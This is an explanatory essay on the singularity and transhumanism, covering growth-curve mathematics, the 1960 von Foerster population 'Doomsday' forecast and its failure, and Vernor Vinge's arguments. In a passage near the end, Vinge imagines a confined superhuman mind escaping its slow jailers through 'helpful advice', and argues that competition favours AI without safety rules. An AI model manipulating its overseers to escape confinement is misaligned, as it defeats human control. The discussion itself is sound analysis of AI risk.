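# The Technological Singularity and Transhumanism: Claims of a Break with Gradual Progress

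## What kind of break do these ideas claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present models to describe. Most writers expect greater-than-human intelligence, usually in machines, to bring it about. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use science and technology to exceed their biological limits. Unlike the singularity, which is a forecast, transhumanism is mainly a judgement about what would be good, though it relies on a loose forecast that technology will eventually let humans exceed those limits.

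The terms "singularity" and "transhumanism" both go back to the 1950s. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of progress approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. The biologist Julian Huxley (1957) wrote of transhumanism in an essay on humanity's responsibility for the future direction of evolution. The movements came decades later. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More dates the modern philosophy to his own 1990 essay, which called for continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Nick Bostrom (2003), the Oxford philosopher who wrote version 2.1 of the movement's *Transhumanist FAQ*, described the aims more concretely as eliminating aging and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Humanists had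 hoped to improve people through education and culture, and transhumanists want to change the organism as well.

Someone who took that programme far enough would become a posthuman, a being that is descended from humans or made by them and has abilities far beyond those of any present human. Bostrom includes wholly artificial minds, "uploads" (minds transferred from a brain to a computer) and biological people whose many small changes have added up. The word does not imply that ordinary humans have died out. Bostrom insists that people cannot become posthuman just by seeing themselves differently, because the change has to reach brains and bodies.

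People understandably treat the two ideas as one, since many of the same authors argue for both. A machine that could out-think every scientist might produce the medicine and brain implants that transhumanists hope for, and people with enhanced brains might build such a machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a singularity, combines them into a single event. His article *Reinventing humanity* (2006), in the magazine *The Futurist*, describes a merger of human brain power with computer power that lets people leave their frail bodies behind and live as long as they choose. He writes that the arrival of that world is in essence the Singularity.

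But neither idea implies the other. A person can expect a singularity and dread it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Someone can also want a longer life and a sharper mind while doubting that any singularity is coming. Bostrom reports that transhumanists differ widely over its probability, and More holds that no specific prediction is essential to their philosophy. More has doubts of his own. In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he objects that the idea is "a little bit too 'singular'", since it involves every technology taking off at the same pace. He thinks a surge is more likely, and that it might trail off.

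### Three claims under one word

The metaphor of a "singularity" comes from both mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, which is surrounded by an event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Some writers have the infinity in mind and others the horizon, which causes much confusion.

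In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. His "accelerating change" school includes Kurzweil and others who argue that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

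Vinge's position, the "event horizon", is that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind once something smarter produces it instead. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play at its level to know where it will move. But the example also suggests that the strong claim goes too far, since a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will probably win.

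The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the smarter minds can work on making minds smarter still. In the strong version of this idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability rises rapidly until physical limits stop it.

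The core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can make that forecast. If the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast is far too slow, because the AIs doing the research would think at the speed of transistors. The strong explosion claim arguably also conflicts with the event-horizon claim, since a surge up to physical limits is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

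Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, counted nine senses of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and noted that Vinge's essay alone uses several. His three main groupings match Yudkowsky's schools. The other senses include a shift to a new form of organisation, literally infinite progress (which few if any authors find plausible) and the inflexion point, when growth is at its fastest and about to slow. An author who uses the word for the inflexion point means nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil means. Researchers who try to align AI with human aims now seldom use the term, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk. These conflicting meanings may be part of the reason.

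Each claim needs its own argument, because each can hold without the others. Bostrom points out that a transformation could be abrupt without being unforeseeable. Sandberg describes how progress can seem abrupt without accelerating. In his example, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises in a straight line from far below and eventually passes it. If people pay little attention to differences among machines much less capable than themselves, the machines will seem to stand still for a long time and then shoot past.

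### Four ways to grow

The formula for a growth curve determines whether it leads to a break at a definite date. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time is constant. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling times shrink. In hyperbolic growth, they shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

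Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and takes 16 years to reach 2. It could go on in any of the four ways:

| Growth | Years for each of the first four doublings | Years to reach 16 | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 240 | never |
| Exponential | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 | never |
| Double-exponential | 16, 8, 5⅓, 4 | 33⅓ | never |
| Hyperbolic | 16, 8, 4, 2 | 30 | at year 32 |

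In the hyperbolic case, successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ years and so on. Each takes half the time remaining before year 32, so infinitely many fit in before then. The curve is 32/(32 − t), where t is years elapsed. It equals 2 at year 16 and 8 at year 28. At year 32 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

In the double-exponential row, the doubling times are 16 years divided by 1, then by 2, by 3, by 4, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. The quantity still grows enormously, doubling about 290 times in a century against six for the exponential, but it has no final date. An observer at year 24 could not tell it from the hyperbola, because the two have matched at each doubling so far. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer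 a date from the historical record.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the same distinctions in terms of feedback, or how the speed at which a quantity A grows depends on its present size. Growth is linear if the speed is the same at every size, exponential if it is proportional to A, and hyperbolic if it is proportional to A² or any other power of A greater than one. Double-exponential growth, with a speed proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, falls in the narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

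People can use the formula without believing that its infinity will occur, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will. The usual view is that the formula will stop matching reality some time before the date it gives, but that until then it may fit better than the alternatives. Sandberg compares it to theories of gravity, which also give infinite values at certain points. Physicists take these values as signs that the theories don't apply there, and they still use them everywhere else. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

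### Natural selection and substrate

Many authors call the coming change a stage of evolution, so the ordinary meaning of that word matters. Natural selection, the mechanism Charles Darwin set out in 1859, occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others because of the traits they carry. The more successful variants become more common with each generation, though nobody plans or chooses the result. If one individual in a thousand carries a heritable variant that leads to 1 per cent more offspring, the variant needs about 700 generations to spread to half the population in the simplest model. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is about 17,000 years. New variants arise by chance, mostly through errors in copying genes, and selection cannot favour a variant that is harmful now because it would be useful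 later. A "fitter" organism is one that leaves more offspring in its particular surroundings, and it need not be cleverer, more complex or morally better.

A substrate is the physical material in which a mind or a computation runs, such as neurons or silicon. Every mind that natural selection has produced runs on living cells. Most transhumanists, by More's account, think that a mind needs a substrate but that it need not be biological. They are functionalists, who define a mental state such as a belief or a desire by what causes it and what it causes in turn, so anything that plays the same role counts as the same state. More imagines a brain in which synthetic parts gradually replace the neurons and support the same level of function, and he thinks that the same mind and personality might persist. Some critics take this for a belief in a soul that can exist apart from the body. That seems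 a misreading, since functionalists hold that a mind must always run on something.

### Rupture, smooth curve or next step

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technology speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Within a few pages, he calls the resulting Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" and "the next step in evolution", but also writes that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite.

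The first two descriptions are compatible if the rupture lies in people's experience of the curve. Kurzweil tells the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion, and growing it would take fields twice the size of the Earth's surface. The doubling rule stays the same throughout, but the emperor can no longer supply the rice. Similarly, a smooth curve can cross an important limit, such as the speed at which people can follow events. The date of the break then depends on the limit as well as the curve. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, and the year in which it appears to do so changes with the vertical scale of the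 graph.

Vinge makes a stronger claim that does not depend on the shape of any curve. He expects a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. But humans came to differ from other animals over many generations of ordinary descent, so even by his own comparison, small steps can add up to a difference in kind.

"Evolution" is just as ambiguous. Max More regards human nature as one point along an evolutionary pathway that people can now learn to redirect. If evolution means natural selection, deliberate redesign departs from it, because foresight replaces blind variation and a new trait can spread without anyone having children. Kurzweil uses the word for any process in which the methods produced by one stage are used to create the next. Technology continues evolution in that sense almost by definition, and calling it evolution doesn't establish whether the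 change would be gradual or welcome.

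## Who first calculated a date for the break, and what happened?

Decades before anyone expected intelligent machines to cause a break in history, a few writers noticed that events were speeding up and tried to work out where the acceleration would end. One of the earliest was the American historian Henry Adams. He chose coal as a quantity to follow through the nineteenth century, and roughly estimated that the power people got from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In 1904, as Fisher and Severini recount, he turned this doubling into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended the law to "Thought", which he believed progressed as regularly as a body in motion.

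Adams needed a different rule from coal's constant doubling time to calculate a date, because a quantity that grows that way never becomes infinite. In 1909 he divided history into phases, a notion he took from physical chemistry, and supposed that each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last √300 years, or about 17, and a final phase about four more. Thought would then reach its limit around 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might run a century longer, which would move the end only to about 2025.

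The rule is flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 gives a phase of about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 gives 60 months, or five years. The length of a historical phase can't depend on whether the historian counts in years or months. Adams had noticed a real acceleration, but his date depended on his choice to count in years.

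John von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" came with no date or formula. It survives because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in 1958, in a tribute after von Neumann's death. By Ulam's account, they had talked about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. The remark mentions neither machines that out-think people nor infinite speed, though later writers often treat von Neumann as the founder of the whole idea. In mathematics, a function takes on almost every possible value near an essential singularity, rather than simply climbing as 1/x does. If von Neumann chose the word with that in mind, he meant something closer to Vinge's unpredictability than to runaway growth, but one remembered sentence is too little evidence to tell.

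### A population that speeds up its own growth

In 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois used two thousand years of human population data to calculate a date for the break. They published it in *Science* in a paper called *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

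They began with what they called productivity, the yearly births per person minus the yearly deaths per person. If N is the population and a its productivity, the population grows at the rate dN/dt = aN. When a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population gets more crowded, which gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off. This curve describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

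Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions, rather than compete for food as flies and bacteria do, until the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better, so each member's productivity, a, would rise with the number of members, N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from data. They cited the growth of cities and mass communication as support, but they offered the assumption tentatively and tested it mainly by checking whether the resulting curve fitted history.

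### Where the infinity comes from

The case k = 1 is the easiest to solve, and it turned out to be very close to the one that fitted. Here productivity is proportional to population, so a = cN for some constant c, and the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the population:

dN/dt = cN²

Dividing both sides by N² gives an equation for the reciprocal, 1/N:

d(1/N)/dt = −c

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. If the population is N₀ at the start, then after t years 1/N = 1/N₀ − ct, a straight line that reaches zero at the date t₀ = 1/(cN₀). Turning the reciprocal back into a population gives

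N = (1/c) / (t₀ − t)

The reciprocal of the population falls steadily to zero on that date, which would require the population to be infinite.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, uses the rounded version N = 215 billion / (2027 − t), where N is world population and t is the year. On that formula, each additional billion people adds almost half a percentage point to the annual growth rate. Each person's share of the world's land, which is proportional to 1/N, shrinks by about 635 square metres a year. The share in 1960 was about 42,500 square metres, so at that rate it would reach zero in 67 years, in 2027. The formula gives 1.1 billion people in 1827, 2.2 billion in 1927 and 4.3 billion in 1977, all close to the actual figures. Population would then have doubled by 2002 and again by 2014.

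### The formula and its date

To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day. They threw out any that seemed to be copies of others. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

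where t is the calendar year. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the exponent, 0.990, had a margin of 0.009. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent, which is impressive for a period that includes the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution.

The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but a margin of 5.5 years can't single out a day. Friday 13 November 2026 was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, so the precision was almost certainly a joke. Other parts of the paper have the same deadpan tone. Extended backwards, the formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at 24 billion years at most. Readers could therefore see that the formula failed badly for the distant past before anyone could test its prediction for the future.

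Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that technology would go on feeding everyone, as it had for a hundred generations, but that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on the birth rate that would work like a thermostat and cut births to about half the 1960 level. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster, who had three children, did not really believe in an infinite population and favoured heavier taxes on families with more than two.

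It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern found from his papers that he had planned to have humanity "choke" before he settled on the funnier "squeezed". But von Foerster also defended the paper at length, and once drafted a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke.

### Why the fit held and then failed

Demographers objected from the start. One obvious flaw, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. On von Foerster's formula, the doubling time would have dropped below nine months in about May 2025, so the curve had to fail by then. One critic, Harold Dorn, expected it to fail much sooner. He wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events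 showed it to be unreliable.

The 1960 forecast that Earth's population would reach infinity did well for about thirty years. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the forecast consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's follow-up, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, which is listed in his *Papers on World Population*.

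The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population. The figures for 1975 and 2000 come from Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026), and the actual figure for 2024 is a United Nations estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

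In 1975 the formula's population figure was too low. Annual population growth had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, while the formula's growth rate that year was only about 1.6 per cent. The formula's rate did not reach 2.3 per cent until about 1984, when the real rate had been falling for two decades. Because the population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the earlier years, the formula's figure did not overtake it until around 1993.

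This explains why accounts differ over when the formula failed. Korotayev, looking at the shape of the curve, says that population began to leave the hyperbolic path in the early 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, looking at total population, gives 1993 in an article that SciTechDaily published as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

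Population growth slowed because the cause of its acceleration had a limit. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, attributes the growth of recent centuries mainly to falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent, and growth can accelerate further only if women have ever more babies. Instead they had fewer, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had recommended.

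Surveys find that people almost everywhere want about two children, so Ediev thinks humanity had a built-in peoplo-stat. His explanation seems to fit the facts better than the idea that the paper's warning helped to prevent what it predicted. MacEachern says that the world began to do what the paper recommended, which might suggest such an effect, but most couples who chose a small family had presumably never heard of the equation.

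### More people, more ideas

Ediev thinks the old fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, and more knowledge keeps more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer had worked out a model of this kind in 1993. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will have twice as many inventions. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a plough, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population.

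Kremer's second step came from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply. On this view, better farming before modern times led to more people and left the average person about as poor as before. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size. This gives von Foerster's equation, dN/dt = cN², without the game against nature, and Kremer explains more clearly why a larger population should help.

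He also looked for evidence in four regions that rising seas separated when the last ice age ended: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 their ranking by population density did match their ranking by size. The match is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

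In Kremer's model, the feedback loop stopped because people no longer turned higher incomes into larger families after the 1960s, although they kept having ideas. The loop might restart if machines could do the inventing, since money can buy machines. Some hyperbolic models of AI progress are based on this possibility.

### The same curve in lists of milestones

Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of long-run history, has argued that the hyperbola describes much more than population. He took two lists of turning points in the history of life and humanity. Theodore Modis compiled the first, which Kurzweil later used in his own argument for a singularity. The version Kurzweil used has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second, which is shorter and runs from the origin of life to the collapse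 of the communist bloc.

Korotayev divided one by the number of years between each milestone and the next to get a rate of change, and then looked for the curve that fitted the rates best. For the Modis list it was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

which gives about one major change per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with a constant of 1.886 and a final date of 2027. Both curves account for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in the rates.

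Modis and Panov chose which events to count, so their results may reflect those choices. When Korotayev first saw the lists, he doubted their selection and dating of events, and he says most historians would too. He changed his mind because the lists were independent. Neither man knew of the other's work, their sources did not overlap, and for the long stretch between the first mammals and modern humans they mostly chose different events. Korotayev thought the curves should not have agreed so closely if the choices were arbitrary.

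But the agreement could also come from how people choose events. In the Modis list, each event is very roughly half as far from the present as the one before it: 4 billion years ago, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million, 210 million, and so on down to 100 years and 50. Anyone who tries to cover all of history in a couple of dozen entries will tend to space them this way, because people know and care about recent events in finer detail. A list with that spacing produces a hyperbola that reaches infinity soon after the list was made. The high score for the fit is weak evidence of a law, because the gaps range from billions of years to less than fifty, and over so wide a range events can be moved a good deal without spoiling the line. Two people who independently chose events this way would get the same curve, so their agreement doesn't show whether the curve comes from a law of evolution or from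 the way they chose.

The dates are also less reliable than they seem. Panov had already calculated a singularity date of 2004 from his own list, using a different technique. Korotayev says it is largely chance that Panov's list and world population both give dates of about 2027.

He also does not expect runaway growth. Population growth began to slow a few decades before the date when its curve would have reached infinity, so he concludes that the pace of technological and social change has probably passed its peak as well, and that dates near 2029 mark the turn. This is the inflexion-point sense of "singularity". The evidence for it is also thin, since it rests mostly on an analogy with population, where the slowdown had a specific cause, smaller families.

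### What a failed date tells us about the method

The subtitle of the 1960 paper forecasts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for two thousand years. Events never refuted that forecast because the population stopped growing that way. A forecaster could infer from the formula, which gives an infinite population in about 2026, that the pattern would end by then, but not what would end it or how early.

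The margin of 5.5 years accounts for uncertainty in the formula's constants, but not for the chance that the formula has the wrong form. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the curve still fits the historical data reasonably well to the eye with different constants, an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100.

More data doesn't remove the problem. Von Foerster and colleagues boasted that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. Before that it was slower, and at first exponential. Similarly, Birchenall points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

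Yakovenko's fit to population data after 1700 reaches infinity in 2030, and he argues that the population will actually peak that year. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. The later date looks much more likely because the UN's projections start from the ages of people now alive and from birth and death rates, while Yakovenko extrapolates the infinity from a hyperbola and the peak from a symmetrical curve.

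A more flexible equation can describe the slowdown, but only after the event. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use an equation with a constant K that is positive when a larger population speeds up its own growth and negative when it slows that growth. The equation matches population well before and after 1970 if K changes from 0.072 to −0.032 at about that time, but nothing in the equation makes K change. Zaccone and Trachenko suggest rising education as a possible cause. A forecaster in 1960 would have needed that kind of information and could not have got it from the curve.

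When the day came, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where many people were thinking about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Birchenall had already compared von Foerster's forecast with forecasts of AI. He accepts von Foerster's mathematics and attributes the error to treating a temporary pattern as a universal law. He thinks forecasts of AI can go wrong in the same way, since present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. He applies the same caution to people who now fear depopulation. In a mock prophecy, he extended Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world until nobody was left.

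The warning is fair, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular acceleration will stop. For that, it helps to ask which step in the feedback will fail first. In population growth, it was the step from higher income to more children. The break was visible in the annual growth rate by the 1970s, but not in the total population until the 1990s.

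## What did Vernor Vinge add to the idea?

Adams and von Foerster found their dates by extending a curve. Vernor Vinge began with a cause, the arrival of something smarter than people.

In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge traced the idea to a 1982 panel discussion, where he first used the phrase "technological singularity". In January 1983 he published a 900-word column on the idea in the magazine *Omni*, comparing the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

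Von Neumann's remark seems to have been about ordinary technological progress becoming too fast to follow. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity is superhuman intelligence, and faster progress is its result. If human engineers kept inventing at an ever faster rate but never built anything smarter than themselves, that could satisfy von Neumann's description, but Vinge calls it a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. He took this picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a comfortable golden age.

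### The wall in front of the novelists

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the problem, since they try to describe in detail what technology might do. When they extrapolated most carefully, they kept arriving at beings whose thoughts no author could imagine, and he called this an "opaque wall" across the future. To get around it, he wrote in the *Omni* column, a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world stays simple enough to understand.

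His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) takes a different approach and never shows the Singularity. According to Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), the plot depends on "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops. People emerge from them to find that everyone else has vanished, and a policeman among them has to solve a murder on an almost empty Earth. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the book only implies that a Singularity took place while the survivors were in stasis. Later Vinge wrote stories set in a "Slow Zone", where nobody achieves superhuman intelligence and technical progress runs out within a few hundred years.

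By 1993 Vinge thought that even stories of travel between planets were set in a future that writers could not foresee. But a novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about the world, because novelists need characters whose thoughts they can put on the page, and forecasters often don't.

### Four routes and a window

Vinge gave his fullest argument in 1993, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He named four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly.

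Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But by his own account the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than they look. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and from that curve he concluded that the event would come within thirty years. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) stood by the same schedule.

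Predicting from hardware trends when computers will match the brain requires knowing how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew in 1992. At a workshop that year, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to the range Vinge gave. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, a gap that would close in about 15 years if computing power doubled every eighteen months. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed and that the gap might be a factor of ten billion, which would take about 50 years to close at the same rate.

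Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive some time after the hardware was good enough. The range of dates he predicted was a fairly wide educated guess.

### A faster mind or a different one

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would live through a year in about 32 seconds.

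Vinge used a thought experiment to dispute Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. In it, a person is locked in a house with a narrow data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, or a minute or two of the jailers', the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. The argument is less convincing for answers that the jailers can check without trusting the prisoner, such as a mathematical proof. But a machine limited to such answers would be much less useful, and Vinge thought that people would not settle for it.

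Strong superhumanity is harder to describe. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight, and he doubted it would unless someone also rewired it. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts over channels far wider than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not apply to such minds, because those ideas assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited connections between them.

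Even an immortal person would face a version of this. A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that grew enough would feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

The claim that people cannot understand what lies beyond the Singularity depends on the strong kind of superhumanity. A person who thinks very fast is still a person, and might constantly surprise us but remain understandable.

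### Why Vinge thought no ban would hold

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, each advance in automation would still bring an economic, military or artistic advantage. A country that forbade such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He argued that competition would also favour machines without strict built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

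Vinge's argument is strong against a ban by one country, or by several that cannot check on one another. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly kept a very large programme, much as his reasoning would suggest. The argument is weaker where cheating is easy to see, and weaker still where winning the race is itself dangerous.

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge described two states that each believe final victory will go to whoever reaches superhuman intelligence first. They spy on each other with better and better technology and take very big chances in the last hours. He thought such a race "might be a real extinction event". If both governments believed that too, the advantage that drives his argument would largely vanish, but they would have to believe it at the same time, and each would have to know that the other did.

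Vinge thought people could still have some influence over the Singularity. He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche with a small push and has some choice about where to push, though it may not be clear which push is right.

### Building up from people

One possible route to the Singularity was intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through tools, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge thought this was very likely the easier route. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of making a human mind, so adding to one should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building it from scratch. Amplification was also already happening, since every improvement in how people find and share information raises intelligence a little.

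Vinge suggested interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and software that would make groups more effective than their members. He thought a direct brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second if anyone could place the electrodes precisely enough. He even proposed giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

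He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Such events began in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat the best programs. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Intelligence amplification may likewise help only until computers perform as well without people.

So far artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than brain interfaces. This may be partly because AI developers got around the obstacle Vinge had in mind, which was having to work out what a mind is. They could instead train networks on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it from the internet.

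Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he was disappointed. It could create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he gave a better reason to favour it, which was that amplified researchers would have a better chance of keeping up with either a soft or a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible and found it very hard to be optimistic about one. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined a laboratory experiment that finally works and transforms the world within hours, and he cited the Slammer computer worm as an example of how fast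 software can spread.

### How it might fail to arrive

Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. In the 1993 version, engineers would find in the early 2000s that they could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would level off. People would have very powerful machines with excellent sound and pictures, but nothing would ever "wake up".

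By 1998 he suspected the software. He proposed a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

E = k log H

Here E is effectiveness, H is hardware power and k is a constant. Every doubling of H adds the same amount to E, so exponential growth in hardware gives only linear growth in what software can do. Vinge did not claim the law was true, and he admitted he had no measure of "effectiveness".

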